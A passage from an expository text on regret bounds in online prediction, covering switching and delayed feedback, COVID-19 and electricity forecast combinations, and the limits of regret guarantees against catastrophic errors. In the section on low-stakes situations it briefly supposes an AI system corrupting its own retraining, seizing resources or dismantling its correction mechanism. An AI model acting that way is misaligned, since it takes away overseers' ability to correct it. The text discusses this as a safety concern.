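Under square loss, the ηn/8 term disappears and η can be 1/2, so the bound is about 91 after 1,000 rounds. With only five switches in 10,000 rounds, it rises to 114 with a suitably smaller α, whereas the bound for absolute loss rises to 533. György and colleagues report that no method can do better than order (s + 1) ln n for losses of this kind.

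The forecaster has to choose α, and the best value depends on how often the best predictor will change. She can let α fall towards zero as the game goes on, though this makes her regret somewhat higher. *Safe Portfolio Learning from Untrusted Predictions* (2026) instead runs several copies of Fixed Share with different switching rates and combines them by exponential weighting. Each copy switches between following an untrusted investment forecast, doing the reverse, and falling back on a safe choice. Such a safe option also helps when the predictors all fail together. In the hospital example, "always 0.5" would no longer need 667 days to overtake the models.

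### Regret over every window

The forecaster may also want a guarantee for each stretch of time on its own. Adaptive regret is her largest regret over any window of consecutive rounds, measured against the predictor that was best in that window. Cesa-Bianchi, Lugosi and colleagues prove that Fixed Share, with η and α chosen for windows of up to τ rounds, keeps it to at most

√(τ ln(eKτ) / 2).

For ten predictors and windows of 100 rounds, the regret bound is about 20, or 0.20 per round. A forecaster who knew when the window began could restart then and guarantee a bound of 0.107 per round. For windows of ten rounds, the bound is 0.53 per round, so it offers no useful protection in the first rounds after a change, when people may need it most.

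Small adaptive regret implies small switching regret, because a sequence with s switches divides the rounds into at most s + 1 windows. *Non-stationary Bandit Convex Optimization* (2025) extends this argument from switching regret to dynamic regret, in which the standard of comparison can move every round. Dynamic regret suits gradual change, such as a slow drift in the best way to combine two models. *From Switching to Dynamic Regret* (2026) gives a simple way to convert any algorithm with a switching guarantee into one with a dynamic guarantee. The conversion replaces the moving standard with a random sequence that seldom changes but equals the standard on average in each round. For convex losses, the dynamic regret is of order √(n(1 + P)), up to logarithmic factors, where P is the total distance the standard moves.

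*Revisiting Smoothed Online Learning* (2026) notes that no method can make the dynamic regret rate fall to zero in the worst case. If P grows in proportion to n, so does the bound. Some of these algorithms don't require P as an input, but their users still can't tell in advance how strong the guarantee will be.

Switching predictors often can also be expensive in itself, for example if a firm must sign a new contract each time. *Dynamic Regret in Online Convex Optimization with Indicator Switching Costs* (2026) penalizes the learner for each of its own switches. With this penalty, a learner that never restarts can have regret proportional to n, even if the standard changes only once. Combining learners that restart at intervals of 1, 2, 4, 8, … rounds restores the usual order of regret, apart from logarithmic factors.

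Switching regret can also be used to decide how much past data a method should learn from. In *Cost-Sensitive Online Window Size Selection for Portfolio Management* (2026), each predictor uses only the last j days of data, with a different j for each. The forecaster can then rely on predictors with short windows after a change and longer windows in stable periods, without fixing one length in advance.

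### Using stability while it lasts

Many cautious methods, which protect against change, do worse than follow the leader when the predictors' losses are independent draws from a fixed distribution. Ortner surveys algorithms that try to combine the two approaches. One of them, (A,B)-Prod, mixes a cautious algorithm A with a baseline B, such as follow the leader. It raises or lowers A's weight according to how A does compared with B, and leaves B's weight unchanged. Over n rounds, its total loss exceeds B's by at most 2 ln 2, or about 1.4, and A's by at most 2√(n ln n). If B is follow the leader, the mixture therefore does almost as well as B when the losses come from a fixed distribution. When the losses are adversarial, the second bound allows its regret to exceed A's by about 166 over 1,000 rounds. Another algorithm, FlipFlop, alternates between follow the leader and a form of exponential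 weighting, and its regret is at most a constant times the smaller of their two regrets.

Schurz and Paul Thorn made a simpler proposal in 2016. If a forecaster has good reason to expect a certain kind of environment and knows which method is best in it, they advise her to add that method to her pool and keep using meta-induction, rather than rely on the method alone. Her loss rate soon approaches the method's if she is right, and she still has the usual guarantee against the rest of the pool if she is wrong. Adding an eleventh predictor raises the regret bound for 1,000 rounds only from 33.9 to 34.6.

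Their proposal limits her loss much better than (A,B)-Prod if her expectation is false. But if it is true, she may fall up to 34.6 behind the favoured method, compared with at most 1.4 under (A,B)-Prod. The choice depends on how confident she is in her expectation. If the environment changes after a long stable period, however, the favoured method will already have a large lead, so she also needs something like Fixed Share.

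### Outcomes that arrive late

All these guarantees require each outcome to arrive before the next forecast, but a bank may wait years to learn whether a borrower repays a loan. If each outcome arrives 30 rounds late, the forecaster can run 31 copies of exponential weighting in rotation, so that each copy receives the outcome of its last forecast before making another. The copies' regrets add up to at most √(31n ln K / 2). For ten predictors and 1,000 rounds, this bound is 0.189 per round, compared with 0.034 without the delay.

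When delays vary, the bounds usually depend on the total delay, the sum of the delays over all rounds. *Exploiting Curvature in Online Convex Optimization with Delayed Feedback* (2025) shows that for exp-concave losses, delay adds at most on the order of the square root of this total to the regret. Delays count only up to the last round because, as *Universal Online Convex Optimization With Delayed Feedback* (2026) points out, later feedback can't affect any decision. If no outcome arrives in 1,000 rounds, the total delay is 499,500 and its square root is about 707. A bound of this order grows in proportion to the number of rounds, so it guarantees nothing.

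Delayed feedback is especially hard to handle when the world is changing. *A Reduction from Delayed to Immediate Feedback for Online Convex Optimization* (2026) separates the regret that would exist without delay from the regret caused by forecasts changing while outcomes are outstanding. A learner can therefore treat delayed feedback as immediate feedback with a penalty for changing its forecasts. In *Parameter-free Dynamic Regret* (2026), this penalty grows with the number of missing outcomes, so the forecaster has a reason to change slowly when many are missing, even though she may need to change quickly. In *Strongly Adaptive Online Learning with Time-Varying Movement Costs* (2026), the guarantee for each window of time depends mainly on the delays within that window, so a period of severe delays does little to weaken the guarantee for later ones.

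### Outcomes seen only for the chosen predictor

When the forecaster sees only the loss of the predictor she follows, the usual remedy is to choose predictors at random and divide each loss she sees by the probability of choosing that predictor. If she follows a predictor with probability 0.1 and loses 0.3, she records a loss of 3 for it, and she records 0 for it in rounds when she follows another. Her records are right on average, since 0.1 × 3 = 0.3, but much noisier than if she saw every predictor's loss.

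For someone who sees only the loss of the predictor she follows, *Exploration by Optimisation in Partial Monitoring* (2019) gives an algorithm whose regret over n rounds with K predictors is at most √(2nK ln K). For ten predictors and 1,000 rounds this is 0.215 per round, compared with 0.068 when the same algorithm sees every loss. Sometimes she can afford to consult several predictors but not all of them, for instance because financial advisers charge for their forecasts. Seldin, Bartlett and Crammer showed in *Advice-Efficient Prediction with Expert Advice* (2013) that consulting M of the K predictors in each round multiplies the bound for seeing every loss by √(K/M). Consulting five advisers out of ten raises that bound by only about 41 per cent.

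Low regret is harder to achieve when the best predictor changes over time. Ortner cites an algorithm called Exp3.S, whose regret over n rounds, against a strategy that switches s times among K predictors, is of order √(sKn ln(Kn)). With ten predictors and five switches, this is about 0.68 per round after 1,000 rounds and 0.08 after 100,000, ignoring constant factors. A more recent algorithm detects changes and doesn't require the number of changes as an input, provided the rewards come from fixed distributions between changes.

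### Outcomes that nobody ever sees

People often use a model because the truth is expensive to measure. A hospital may use one to read scans so that it doesn't have to order a biopsy for every patient. In most cases, the hospital then never learns whether the model was right.

No regret bound can cover rounds whose outcomes stay hidden. Suppose the pool contains "always 0" and "always 1". Over n such rounds, the forecaster makes the same forecasts whether every outcome is 0 or every outcome is 1. A forecast of p loses p in the first case and 1 − p in the second, so her total losses in the two cases add up to n. She must lose at least n/2 in one of them. One of the predictors loses nothing in that case, so her regret is at least n/2. Always forecasting 0.5 guarantees a regret of at most n/2, so learning cannot improve on that guarantee.

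This is an extreme case of partial monitoring, the general theory of learning from incomplete feedback. *Toward a Classification of Finite Partial-Monitoring Games* (2011) divides games with two possible outcomes into four classes, and *Cleaning up the neighborhood* (2018) completes the classification for any finite number of options and outcomes:

| Class | Smallest regret anyone can guarantee | What the learner faces |
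|---|---|---|
| Trivial | 0 | She has nothing to learn |
| Easy | order √n | She can learn without making costly choices |
| Hard | order n^(2/3) | She must sometimes make a costly choice to learn |
| Hopeless | order n | Feedback can't tell her which option is better |

The hospital can avoid the hopeless class by ordering biopsies for a random sample of patients. It multiplies each checked loss by n/m, where n is the number of patients and m is the expected number of checks, so that the records are again right on average. For K predictors, the usual proof gives an expected regret rate of at most √(2 ln K / m). This bound doesn't depend on the number of patients, so with ten predictors and 100 expected checks it is 0.215 whether there are 1,000 patients or a million. Cesa-Bianchi, Lugosi and Stoltz (2004) proved in *Minimizing Regret with Label Efficient Prediction* that the regret rate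 can fall to zero even if the number of checks grows only slightly faster than ln n.

If each check counts as much as one completely wrong forecast, the best number of checks for 1,000 rounds is about 105, and checks and regret together add up to at most about 314. The forecaster can reduce this total by checking selectively, as Castro, Hellström and van Erven (2023) do in *Adaptive Selective Sampling for Online Prediction with Experts*. In their simulations with 225 predictors and 50,000 rounds, the forecaster asked for far fewer outcomes and had only slightly higher regret than when it knew every outcome.

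The cases to be checked must be selected at random, or the scoring must correct for each case's chance of being checked. If the hospital orders biopsies only when a scan looks suspicious, its records show only how the models do on suspicious scans. A model that misses tumours in normal-looking scans could still have the best record.

The forecaster also needs many more checks when the world changes. Suppose there are 10,000 rounds and the best of ten predictors may change up to five times. The logarithm of the number of possible sequences of predictors is then about 55, compared with 2.3 for the ten predictors alone. To bring the bound to 0.215, the forecaster needs about 2,400 random checks, or roughly one patient in four, instead of 100.

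## Does weighting predictors by past accuracy work on real forecasts?

Weights based on past accuracy have sometimes improved real forecasts and sometimes done worse than equal weights. A forecaster can't tell from the regret bound which to expect, because the bound compares her only with the best single predictor, and in practice the main alternative to a weighted average is a plain average of the whole pool.

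### Real data in random order

Thorn and Schurz (*Attractivity Weighting*, 2016) tested attractivity weighting on 20 data sets covering subjects such as city populations, house prices, mortality rates and rainfall. This method, which Schurz had developed earlier, weights predictors by their lead over the forecaster. Each task was to say which of two items had the higher value, such as which of two German cities had more inhabitants. The predictors were simple cues, such as whether a city has a university. A cue forecast 1 if it favoured the first city, 0 if it favoured the second and 0.5 if it didn't distinguish them.

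The main rival was take-the-best, which ranks the cues by their records and copies the highest-ranked one that distinguishes the two items. Like follow the leader, it relies on one predictor at a time and has no guarantee that holds for every sequence. To test whether attractivity weighting's guarantee comes with worse early results, Thorn and Schurz ran 1,000 games on each data set, with the pairs in random order. Take-the-best usually did slightly better, but its average score was more than 0.01 higher at any point in only four of the 20 data sets. The two methods made the same prediction 98 per cent of the time.

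The random order makes this an easy test, because each cue's accuracy soon stabilizes. The results suggest that a method with the guarantee loses little accuracy in stable conditions, but they are not evidence about how it performs when conditions change.

Czerlinski, Gigerenzer and Goldstein compared several methods on the same data in 1999. On cases outside the data used for fitting, take-the-best was right 71 per cent of the time, equal weights 69 per cent, and multiple regression, which estimates a separate weight for each cue, 68 per cent. In Thorn and Schurz's games regression generally did best, but it had an advantage there because the items it learned from kept coming back in new pairs. With 50 items, for example, about 98 per cent have appeared after 100 pairs, so regression was soon fitting its weights to the same items it had to compare. When Thorn and Schurz added regression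 and two other weighting rules to the pool, attractivity weighting came close to the best method from the early rounds on.

### The forecast combination puzzle

Economists have often found that a plain average of several forecasts does as well as, or better than, an average with estimated weights. They call this the forecast combination puzzle, because weights based on evidence ought to do better than equal weights. *Comparing trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 cases and deaths* (Ray, Brooks and colleagues, 2022) describes a similar pattern in earlier work on infectious diseases, where equal weights often did about as well as weights based on past performance. The paper cites a statistical explanation by Claeskens and colleagues that the weights are themselves uncertain estimates.

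A small example shows how this works. Suppose A and B forecast the same quantity, and their errors are independent and average zero. The variance of the errors is 1 for A and 1.5 for B, so these are also their expected square losses. If the forecaster gives A a weight of w and B the rest, her expected square loss is

w² + 1.5(1 − w)² = 0.6 + 2.5(w − 0.6)².

The best weight for A is therefore 0.6, which gives a loss of 0.6. Equal weights give 0.625, so knowing the best weight would reduce her loss by only 4 per cent. But she has to estimate it from past errors, and she does better than equal weights only if the average squared difference between her estimate and 0.6 is below 0.01. With normally distributed errors, this takes about 23 past rounds. After 12 rounds her expected loss is about 0.645, which is worse than with equal weights.

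Whether estimated weights do better than equal ones depends on how much the predictors differ in accuracy. If A and B were equally good, estimated weights would be worse however long the record was. If the variance of B's errors were 4, equal weights would give a loss of 1.25, while the best weights would give 0.8. Estimated weights would then do better than equal ones on average after two or three rounds. Adding predictors makes the weights harder to estimate, because the forecaster has to estimate more of them from the same number of rounds. A short record also makes this harder, and a learned model that its provider replaces every few months may never build up enough scored forecasts, particularly if the outcomes take weeks to arrive.

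This is consistent with the regret bound, which compares the forecaster only with the best single predictor. In the example that is A, with an expected loss of 1. Equal weights and the estimated weights both do much better. Exponential weighting would eventually put almost all its weight on A, since A has the better record. Its regret rate would then approach zero, as the bound guarantees, but its loss would be close to 1 per round, 60 per cent more than with equal weights.

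She can avoid this by adding the plain average to her pool as a third predictor. It will have the best record of the three, so exponential weighting will come to favour it. For square loss with losses between 0 and 1, the bound on total regret rises only from 1.4 to 2.2.

She could also change how she scores the predictors. After each round, she works out the slope of her own loss, meaning how fast it would have risen if her forecast had been slightly higher. She then gives each predictor a loss equal to its forecast times this slope. If her forecast was too high, the slope is positive, and predictors with lower forecasts gain weight even if they were further from the outcome than she was. A convex loss curve never falls below its tangent, so for any fixed set of weights

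her loss − loss of the fixed average ≤ slope × (her forecast − fixed average).

The right-hand side, summed over the rounds, is her regret under the new scores, which the usual proof bounds. The slope of square loss is between −2 and 2, which doubles the general bound to 2√(n ln K / 2). For ten predictors and 1,000 rounds, she can then be at most 0.068 per round behind the best fixed weights, and therefore at most 0.068 behind equal weights. But equal weights often trail the best fixed weights by less than 0.068, so she can't tell from the bound whether her weights or equal weights will do better in practice.

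### COVID-19 forecasts in the United States and Europe

The US COVID-19 Forecast Hub collected an unusually large pool of forecasts. From April 2020, teams from universities, government and industry sent it weekly forecasts for each state, covering the next four weeks. The hub combined these into ensemble forecasts, which the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used in its official communications. Ray and colleagues, several of whom ran the hub, compared "trained" ensembles, which select or weight teams by past performance, with untrained ones, which treat all teams equally.

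Each forecast was a set of quantiles. According to the forecast, for example, deaths had a 90 per cent chance of not exceeding the 90 per cent quantile. The score was the average of the quantiles' absolute errors, with weights that depended on the quantile and on whether the outcome fell above or below it. If the 90 per cent quantile was 100 deaths, the weighted error was 36 for an outcome of 120 and 4 for an outcome of 80. Lower scores were better.

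The main trained ensemble used the ten teams with the best scores over the previous 12 weeks. It gave each a weight of e^(−θ × relative score), where the relative score compares a team with a simple baseline that projects the latest figure forward. The regret bound for exponential weighting doesn't cover this method, despite the similar formula, because the ensemble used only the last 12 weeks of scores and reset θ each week to the value that would have worked best over those weeks. Ray and colleagues deliberately kept to simple methods because they thought the more complex ones from online learning generally needed more data.

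During development, from July 2020 to April 2021, the trained ensembles had better average scores than the untrained ones. On 3 May 2021 Ray and colleagues fixed the methods for a prospective test, which ran until March 2022. The results of that test were mixed:

| Forecasts | Trained ensemble compared with the equally weighted median |
|---|---|
| Deaths, US states | Better |
| Cases, US states | Worse |
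| Deaths, European countries | Worse |
| Cases, European countries | Worse |

For US deaths, a few teams did well consistently, and the trained ensemble identified them. It beat the equally weighted median nearly every week. Deaths are also easier to forecast than cases because reported cases give some warning of later deaths. The hub adopted the trained ensemble as its official method for deaths in November 2021.

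For US cases, the trained ensemble's average score was worse by about 2,400, in units of weekly cases. Much of the error came at the peaks of epidemic waves. In July 2021, a model called Karlen-pypm was the only one in the hub to forecast rapid growth at the start of the Delta wave, and it had the best score by a wide margin. A few weeks later it had the worst score, because it kept forecasting growth as the wave began to decline. Another model did much the same in the Omicron wave of January 2022. In both waves, the ensemble reacted too late, giving the model more weight just as its accuracy dropped. Follow the leader fails in the same way on an alternating sequence, but these failures happened without an adversary choosing the outcomes.

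Ray and colleagues also worked out which weights would have been best each week. One week's best weights were only weakly related to the next week's. This suggests that the trouble arose because the teams' relative accuracy kept changing, rather than because the formula for turning records into weights was poor.

Limiting any one team's weight to 0.2 or 0.3 considerably improved the trained ensemble's scores for cases, mainly near the peaks. A limit of 0.1, which forces equal weights on the ten selected teams, did worse for both cases and deaths. The hub adopted a limit of 0.3 in January 2022. Ray and colleagues warn that they tested the limits on past data after seeing the problem, so this is weaker evidence than the prospective test.

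In Europe, missing forecasts may explain part of the result. About half the teams covered only a few countries. The ensemble first chose ten teams for the whole continent and then dropped those with no forecast for a given country, so it often had only a few left to combine.

Taking a median instead of a mean made a more consistent difference than the weights did. Teams sometimes submitted wild forecasts because of software errors or faulty data. If nine teams forecast 100 deaths and one forecasts 10,000, the mean is 1,090 and the median is still 100. Such forecasts occasionally made the equally weighted mean fail badly, while the equally weighted median was more stable. The proof of the regret bound uses a weighted mean and doesn't extend to a median. It also assumes losses between 0 and 1, which limits the harm one absurd forecast can do, whereas the hub's score had no upper limit.

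The records also changed, because health authorities often corrected their figures. Ray and colleagues found that the ranking of the teams could depend heavily on whether they used the original or the corrected data. They therefore trained each ensemble only on the figures available at the time. A test that uses corrected figures makes record-based weights look better than they would have been in real use.

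### Electricity demand during the French lockdown

Electricity demand in France changed abruptly when the country went into lockdown in March 2020. In *Adaptive Methods for Short-Term Electricity Load Forecasting During COVID-19 Lockdown in France* (2020), Obst, de Vilmarest and Goude tested whether combining models could cope with the change. All three worked for the electricity company EDF, whose main forecasting model adds up the separate effects of temperature, time of year, recent demand and other factors. The model's error is usually about 1 per cent, but in the first weeks of the lockdown it was about 5 per cent, and people had to correct the forecasts by hand.

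Before the lockdown, the pool contained six models. At the lockdown, Obst and colleagues added six more. Some of these adapted quickly to new data, and one used changes that had already appeared in Italy, where the lockdown began a week earlier. Another treated every day as a Saturday, because weekday demand had started to look like Saturday demand. They combined the models with an algorithm that uses the slope method described above. The table shows the average error as a percentage of demand:

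| | 1 Sept 2019 – 15 March 2020 | 16 March – 15 April | 16 April – 7 June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 1.39 | 4.83 | 3.12 |
| Best single model in that period | 1.26 | 2.73 | 1.59 |
| "Every day is a Saturday" | 8.33 | 6.09 | 8.40 |
| Combination without the Saturday model | 1.28 | 3.01 | 1.44 |
| Combination with the Saturday model | 1.28 | 2.54 | 1.49 |

In the first month of the lockdown, the combination beat the best single model only if it included the Saturday model, which had the largest error of all. The other models tended to forecast too much demand and the Saturday model too little, so their errors partly cancelled. For example, if the others are 2,000 megawatts too high and the Saturday model is 4,000 too low, giving the Saturday model a third of the weight removes the error. Weighting by individual records would have given the Saturday model almost no weight, but the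 slope method immediately gave it a large weight because the model pulled the combined forecast in the right direction.

The model based on Italian data was also useful only for a time. On the first two days of the lockdown, its typical error was 1,984 megawatts, compared with 3,005 for the ordinary model. Italian demand then recovered sooner than French demand, and by the last period the Italian-based model's error was 6.09 per cent, nearly twice the ordinary model's. The combination gave the Italian-based model less weight as the adaptive models caught up.

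These results are good evidence for combining models but weaker evidence for relying on track records. Obst and colleagues knew the date of the lockdown and chose the new models to suit it. They also gave each newcomer a twelfth of the total weight, so half the weight moved to models with no record in the combination. They didn't test a plain average of the same models, so the table doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the weights. They also used actual temperatures instead of forecasts, which makes all the errors smaller than they would be in practice.

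### How close the regret came to its ceiling

We can compare the French results with the regret bound by treating the percentage error as the loss. Before the lockdown, the combination lost 0.0002 more per forecast than the best single model. With six predictors and 197 days, exponential weighting guarantees a regret rate of at most 0.067, which is over 300 times the observed difference. In the first month of the lockdown, the combination without the Saturday model lost 0.0028 more per forecast than the best single model. For a forecaster who started afresh that month with the same 11 models, the bound would have been about 0.20. In the other cases, the combination beat the best single model, so its regret was negative.

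Thorn and Schurz's method also did far better than its worst case. With nine cues and their nine opposites, its regret bound after 100 rounds is 0.42, but it was rarely as much as 0.01 behind take-the-best.

The bound is high because it allows for outcomes that go against the forecaster in every round and for losses as large as the scale permits. Electricity models rarely miss by more than a few per cent, so even a poor choice among them adds little loss on a scale from 0 to 1. A regret far below the bound therefore doesn't show that the weights were good.

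The regret bounds don't apply to the COVID-19 forecasts unless someone sets a maximum loss. Even then, the bounds are loose because the prospective test covered only 46 weekly rounds. For forecasts four weeks ahead, a forecaster with ten predictors would have to rotate four copies of exponential weighting, and her regret rate could reach 0.32 of the maximum loss. If she used Fixed Share to try to match the best sequence of teams with up to five switches, the bound would be about 0.54 even if every outcome arrived without delay. An epidemic that changes direction every few months doesn't provide enough rounds for these guarantees to be useful.

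In the COVID-19 data, past accuracy was a poor guide when the teams' ranking depended on the phase of the epidemic and the phase changed before the scores could reflect it. Ray and colleagues suggest making the weights depend on recent trends, so that a team gains weight in conditions like those where it did well before. Forecasters have tried this for influenza, where they have many seasons of data. But a team that has forecast only one or two waves has almost no record of its accuracy at a peak.

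## Does low regret protect against a single catastrophic error?

A regret bound covers total loss over many rounds and doesn't limit the loss in any one of them. The bound is therefore the same for an electricity company that can recover from a bad forecast the next day and for a surgeon who relies on a bad forecast and may not get a second chance with that patient.

### The bound in units of the largest loss

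For ten predictors and 10,000 rounds, with a loss of at most 1 per round, the regret bound is about 107. The forecaster's total loss may therefore exceed the best predictor's by the equivalent of about 107 worst possible errors. This hardly matters if the worst error costs one pound, but if it is a patient's death, the theorem allows about 107 more deaths than the best predictor would have caused, even though the regret rate is only 0.011.

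Rescaling the losses doesn't help. Suppose everyday errors carry a loss of up to 1 and a disaster carries a loss of 1,000. To apply the theorem, the forecaster has to divide every loss by 1,000 and then multiply the bound by 1,000. Her regret can reach about 107,000, or 10.7 per round, which is more than ten times the worst everyday error. She also learns more slowly. The recommended learning rate for 10,000 rounds is 0.043 per unit of scaled loss, which is 0.000043 per unit of everyday loss. A predictor that made the worst everyday error in all 10,000 rounds would still keep 65 per cent of its original weight.

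She could instead count a disaster as 1, no worse than the worst everyday error. This brings the bound back to 107, but she may then favour the wrong predictor. Suppose A loses 0.01 on each ordinary day and misses the one disaster in 10,000 days, while B loses 0.03 every day, including the day of the disaster. On the capped scale, A has lost about 101 and B 300, so she mostly follows A. With the disaster counted at its true size, A has lost about 1,100.

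Even if the forecaster knows that some predictor will never lose anything, her regret bound falls only to ln K, which for ten predictors is 2.3, still more than the loss from one disaster. A better way of weighting records couldn't remove the risk either, because there are no records in the first round. Suppose two predictors recommend opposite actions in that round, and one of the actions is fatal. Whatever rule she uses to choose, she will pick one of the actions with a probability of at least one half, and that action could be the fatal one. The same can happen much later, if two predictors with equally good records disagree for the first time about something dangerous.

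### Losses without a ceiling

If losses have no upper limit, no finite regret bound can hold for every sequence. A forecaster who chooses between two predictors must follow one of them with a probability of at least one half. If that predictor loses B and the other loses nothing, her expected regret after one round is at least B/2, and B can be arbitrarily large. *Online Learning in Case of Unbounded Losses Using the Follow Perturbed Leader* (2010) studies a game of this kind, in which a predictor's loss in one round can be any positive or negative number. Any useful guarantee for such a game has to depend on the size of the losses or restrict them.

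One restriction is to treat losses as random and limit how often very large ones occur. If the average of loss^(1+a) has an upper limit for some a between 0 and 1, very large losses must be rare, though a smaller a permits more of them. *Prediction with Expert Advice under Heavy-Tailed Losses* (2026) shows that every forecaster's worst-case regret is then at least of order n^(1/(1+a)), ignoring its dependence on K. This is the familiar √n when a = 1, but it is n^0.91 when a = 0.1, so the regret rate hardly falls as n grows.

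The construction behind this result shows why track records help so little. One of the K predictors never loses anything, and each of the others has an average of only (ln K)/8 large losses in the whole game. For ten predictors this average is 0.29, so each dangerous predictor has about a 75 per cent chance of finishing with a perfect record.

Logarithmic loss has no upper limit. A predictor that gives an event zero probability has an infinite loss if the event occurs. The Bayesian forecaster avoids an infinite loss if at least one predictor with positive weight gave the event a probability above zero. Suppose nine of ten equally weighted predictors give a flood zero probability and the tenth gives it 0.01. Her forecast is then 0.001. If the flood comes, her loss is 6.9 and the tenth predictor's is 4.6. The difference is ln 10, the most the bound allows. But if all ten gave the flood zero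 probability, all their losses and hers are infinite, so her regret is undefined.

Forecasters can prevent this by keeping every probability between, say, 0.001 and 0.999, so that the loss never exceeds about 6.9. This limit applies only to the score and does not reduce the damage from the flood.

### What a clean record shows

Someone who fears a disaster may look for a predictor that has never caused one. Statisticians can assess such a record with the rule of three, which Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend to surgeons who have not yet seen a particular complication. If something has not happened in n cases, and n is more than 30, the upper limit of the 95 per cent confidence interval for its probability is about 3/n. So after 3,000 trials without an error, the upper limit for a predictor's error rate is about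 0.1 per cent.

The rule follows from the chance of n error-free trials, which is (1 − p)ⁿ if the error rate is p. This equals 5 per cent when p is about 3/n, because ln 0.05 is about −3. At any higher error rate, the chance of a record with no errors is less than 5 per cent.

A limit on the error rate is useful when errors are small but gives weak protection against disasters. An error rate of 0.1 per cent would still produce about ten errors in the next 10,000 uses. A user would need about three million error-free trials to be 95 per cent confident that the chance of even one error in 10,000 uses is at most 1 per cent.

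The limit is weaker still if she chose the predictor for its clean record. Suppose ten predictors each have an error rate of 0.1 per cent and their errors are independent. Each has a 5 per cent chance of making no errors in 3,000 trials, so there is a 40 per cent chance that at least one makes none. To allow for a choice among K predictors, she can replace 3/n with ln(K/0.05)/n, which raises the limit for ten predictors from 0.10 to 0.18 per cent.

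The rule also requires the trials to be independent and the error rate to be constant, as O'Reilly's *Case Summary* notes. Suppose the 3,000 trials are 100 scans from each of 30 hospitals, and the model reads either all or none of a hospital's scans correctly. That leaves only 30 independent trials, and the upper limit on the error rate is about 10 per cent.

Without such assumptions, a clean record does not limit how large the next error can be. A predictor can be right for 3,000 rounds and then incur a loss of 1 in round 3,001, perhaps because the world has changed or because someone designed it to fail once people trusted it. The regret theorem still holds on this sequence, since a single error adds at most 1 to the forecaster's regret.

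### When no single decision matters much

Low regret may be enough if no single error is serious. Paul Christiano, who works on AI alignment (making AI systems do what people intend), calls a situation low-stakes if people care very little about any small number of decisions and only care about an AI system's average behaviour over periods much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain it. When conditions change, the system may do badly for a while, but retraining on the new cases improves it, and its mistakes in the meantime do little total harm. Christiano compares this to a regret bound.

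In his formal version, ρ is the largest difference that any one decision can make to the final result, assuming all later decisions are good, and k is the number of rounds before the system can learn from a decision. The aim is to come within order ρk√n of what a well-behaved system would achieve. Since ρ includes everything that follows from a decision, the full damage from an irreversible mistake counts in the round where the system makes it. Achieving this aim is useful only if ρk, roughly the damage the system can do before anyone retrains it, is small compared with the total value at stake.

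The delay can make the stakes high even if each decision is minor. Suppose a bank uses a model to approve 1,000 loans of £10,000 a month and learns after two years whether borrowers repay. The bank can lose at most £10,000 on each loan, but k is 24,000 and ρk is £240 million. Splitting a large decision into many small ones gives little protection if the same model makes them all, because its errors may all occur together.

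The mathematical argument also requires convex losses, which neural networks don't have. Christiano thinks neural networks will probably behave as if a similar bound held, but he doesn't have a proof.

He also doubts that the low-stakes condition will always hold. It requires that AI systems can't quickly corrupt the process that retrains them or take control of resources away from people. A system might respond to unfamiliar conditions by dismantling the mechanism meant to correct it. People would then have no later rounds in which to repair the damage, so a low average error rate would not protect them. He therefore treats avoiding catastrophes as a separate problem from making good low-stakes decisions.

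Low-stakes situations can also be unsafe. Christiano points out that things can go badly wrong through thousands of small steps if people can't understand what each one does. A regret bound wouldn't reveal this, because it covers only losses that people can score.

### Multiplying the chances of survival

When the stakes are high, a guarantee has to rest on more than track records. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) show in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* that access to a mentor can be enough if similar situations carry similar risks. In their model, an agent (a program that chooses actions) receives an input describing its situation in each round. It then either acts on its own or asks the mentor, such as a doctor supervising a medical AI. If it asks, it learns what the mentor would do and does the same.

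The payoff in each round is the chance of avoiding catastrophe in that round, given that none has happened yet. The agent's overall chance of avoiding catastrophe is therefore the product of its payoffs, not their sum. If the payoff is 0.9999 in each of 10,000 rounds, the overall chance is 0.37. The basic bound allows a total excess risk of up to 107. If the agent instead had that much excess risk, spread evenly over the rounds, its overall chance would be about 10⁻⁴⁷.

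A regret rate that falls to zero is therefore not enough. Plaut and colleagues define regret as the mentor's overall chance of avoiding catastrophe minus the agent's, and they require this difference to fall to zero as the number of rounds grows, which they call subconstant regret. This is possible even though each further round can only add risk, because the agent can take the planned number of rounds into account from the start. For example, if it limits its extra risk to 1/n² per round over n rounds, the total is at most 1/n, or 0.0001 for 10,000 rounds.

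Low regret guarantees only that the agent is almost as likely as the mentor to avoid a catastrophe. If the mentor has a 99 per cent chance of getting through all the rounds safely and the agent's regret is 0.02, the agent has a 97 per cent chance. If the mentor is certain to cause a catastrophe, the agent can cause one too and still have zero regret.

The agent never observes the payoffs, because in practice people see only whether a catastrophe happened and not how likely it was. It therefore needs some way to apply the mentor's advice to new cases. Plaut and colleagues assume what they call local generalization. Suppose the agent faces input x and takes the action that the mentor would take for a different input x′. Its chance of avoiding catastrophe then differs from the chance it would have had with the mentor's action for x by at most

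L × (distance between x and x′),

where L is a constant. Suppose the inputs are the sizes of spots on X-rays, and L is 0.01 per millimetre. Treating a 3.1 mm spot as the mentor would treat a 3 mm spot then adds at most 0.001 to the risk.

This assumption isn't enough by itself. Plaut and colleagues prove that if the agent asks the mentor for help in a share of rounds that falls to zero, its worst-case regret approaches 1, meaning it is almost certain to cause a catastrophe that the mentor would certainly have avoided. This is true even if the inputs are random numbers between 0 and 1 and the agent knows all of them in advance.

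The proof divides the numbers from 0 to 1 into equal sections. In each section, one of two actions is perfectly safe and the other is slightly risky, and the agent can't use advice about one section to learn about the others. The risk from the wrong action is highest in the middle of a section and falls to zero at its edges, so that local generalization holds. Suppose there are a million rounds, 10,000 sections and 1,000 questions, and L is 1. The agent never asks about at least 90 per cent of the sections, so it has to guess there and is wrong about half the time. It makes roughly 450,000 mistakes, with an average risk of 0.000025 each. Its chance of avoiding catastrophe is about one in 77,000.

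There have to be far more sections than questions, and far fewer sections than rounds. With a million sections, each mistake would carry so little risk that the agent would have at least a 60 per cent chance of avoiding catastrophe even if it were wrong every time.

### Learning from a mentor

The agent can do much better if the mentor's policy, the rule that assigns an action to each input, comes from a known class that is simple enough to learn. Plaut and colleagues give two versions of this condition for choices between two actions. In the first, the class has a finite Littlestone dimension, which is the number of mistakes an adversary can force even the best learner to make when some policy in the class is always right.

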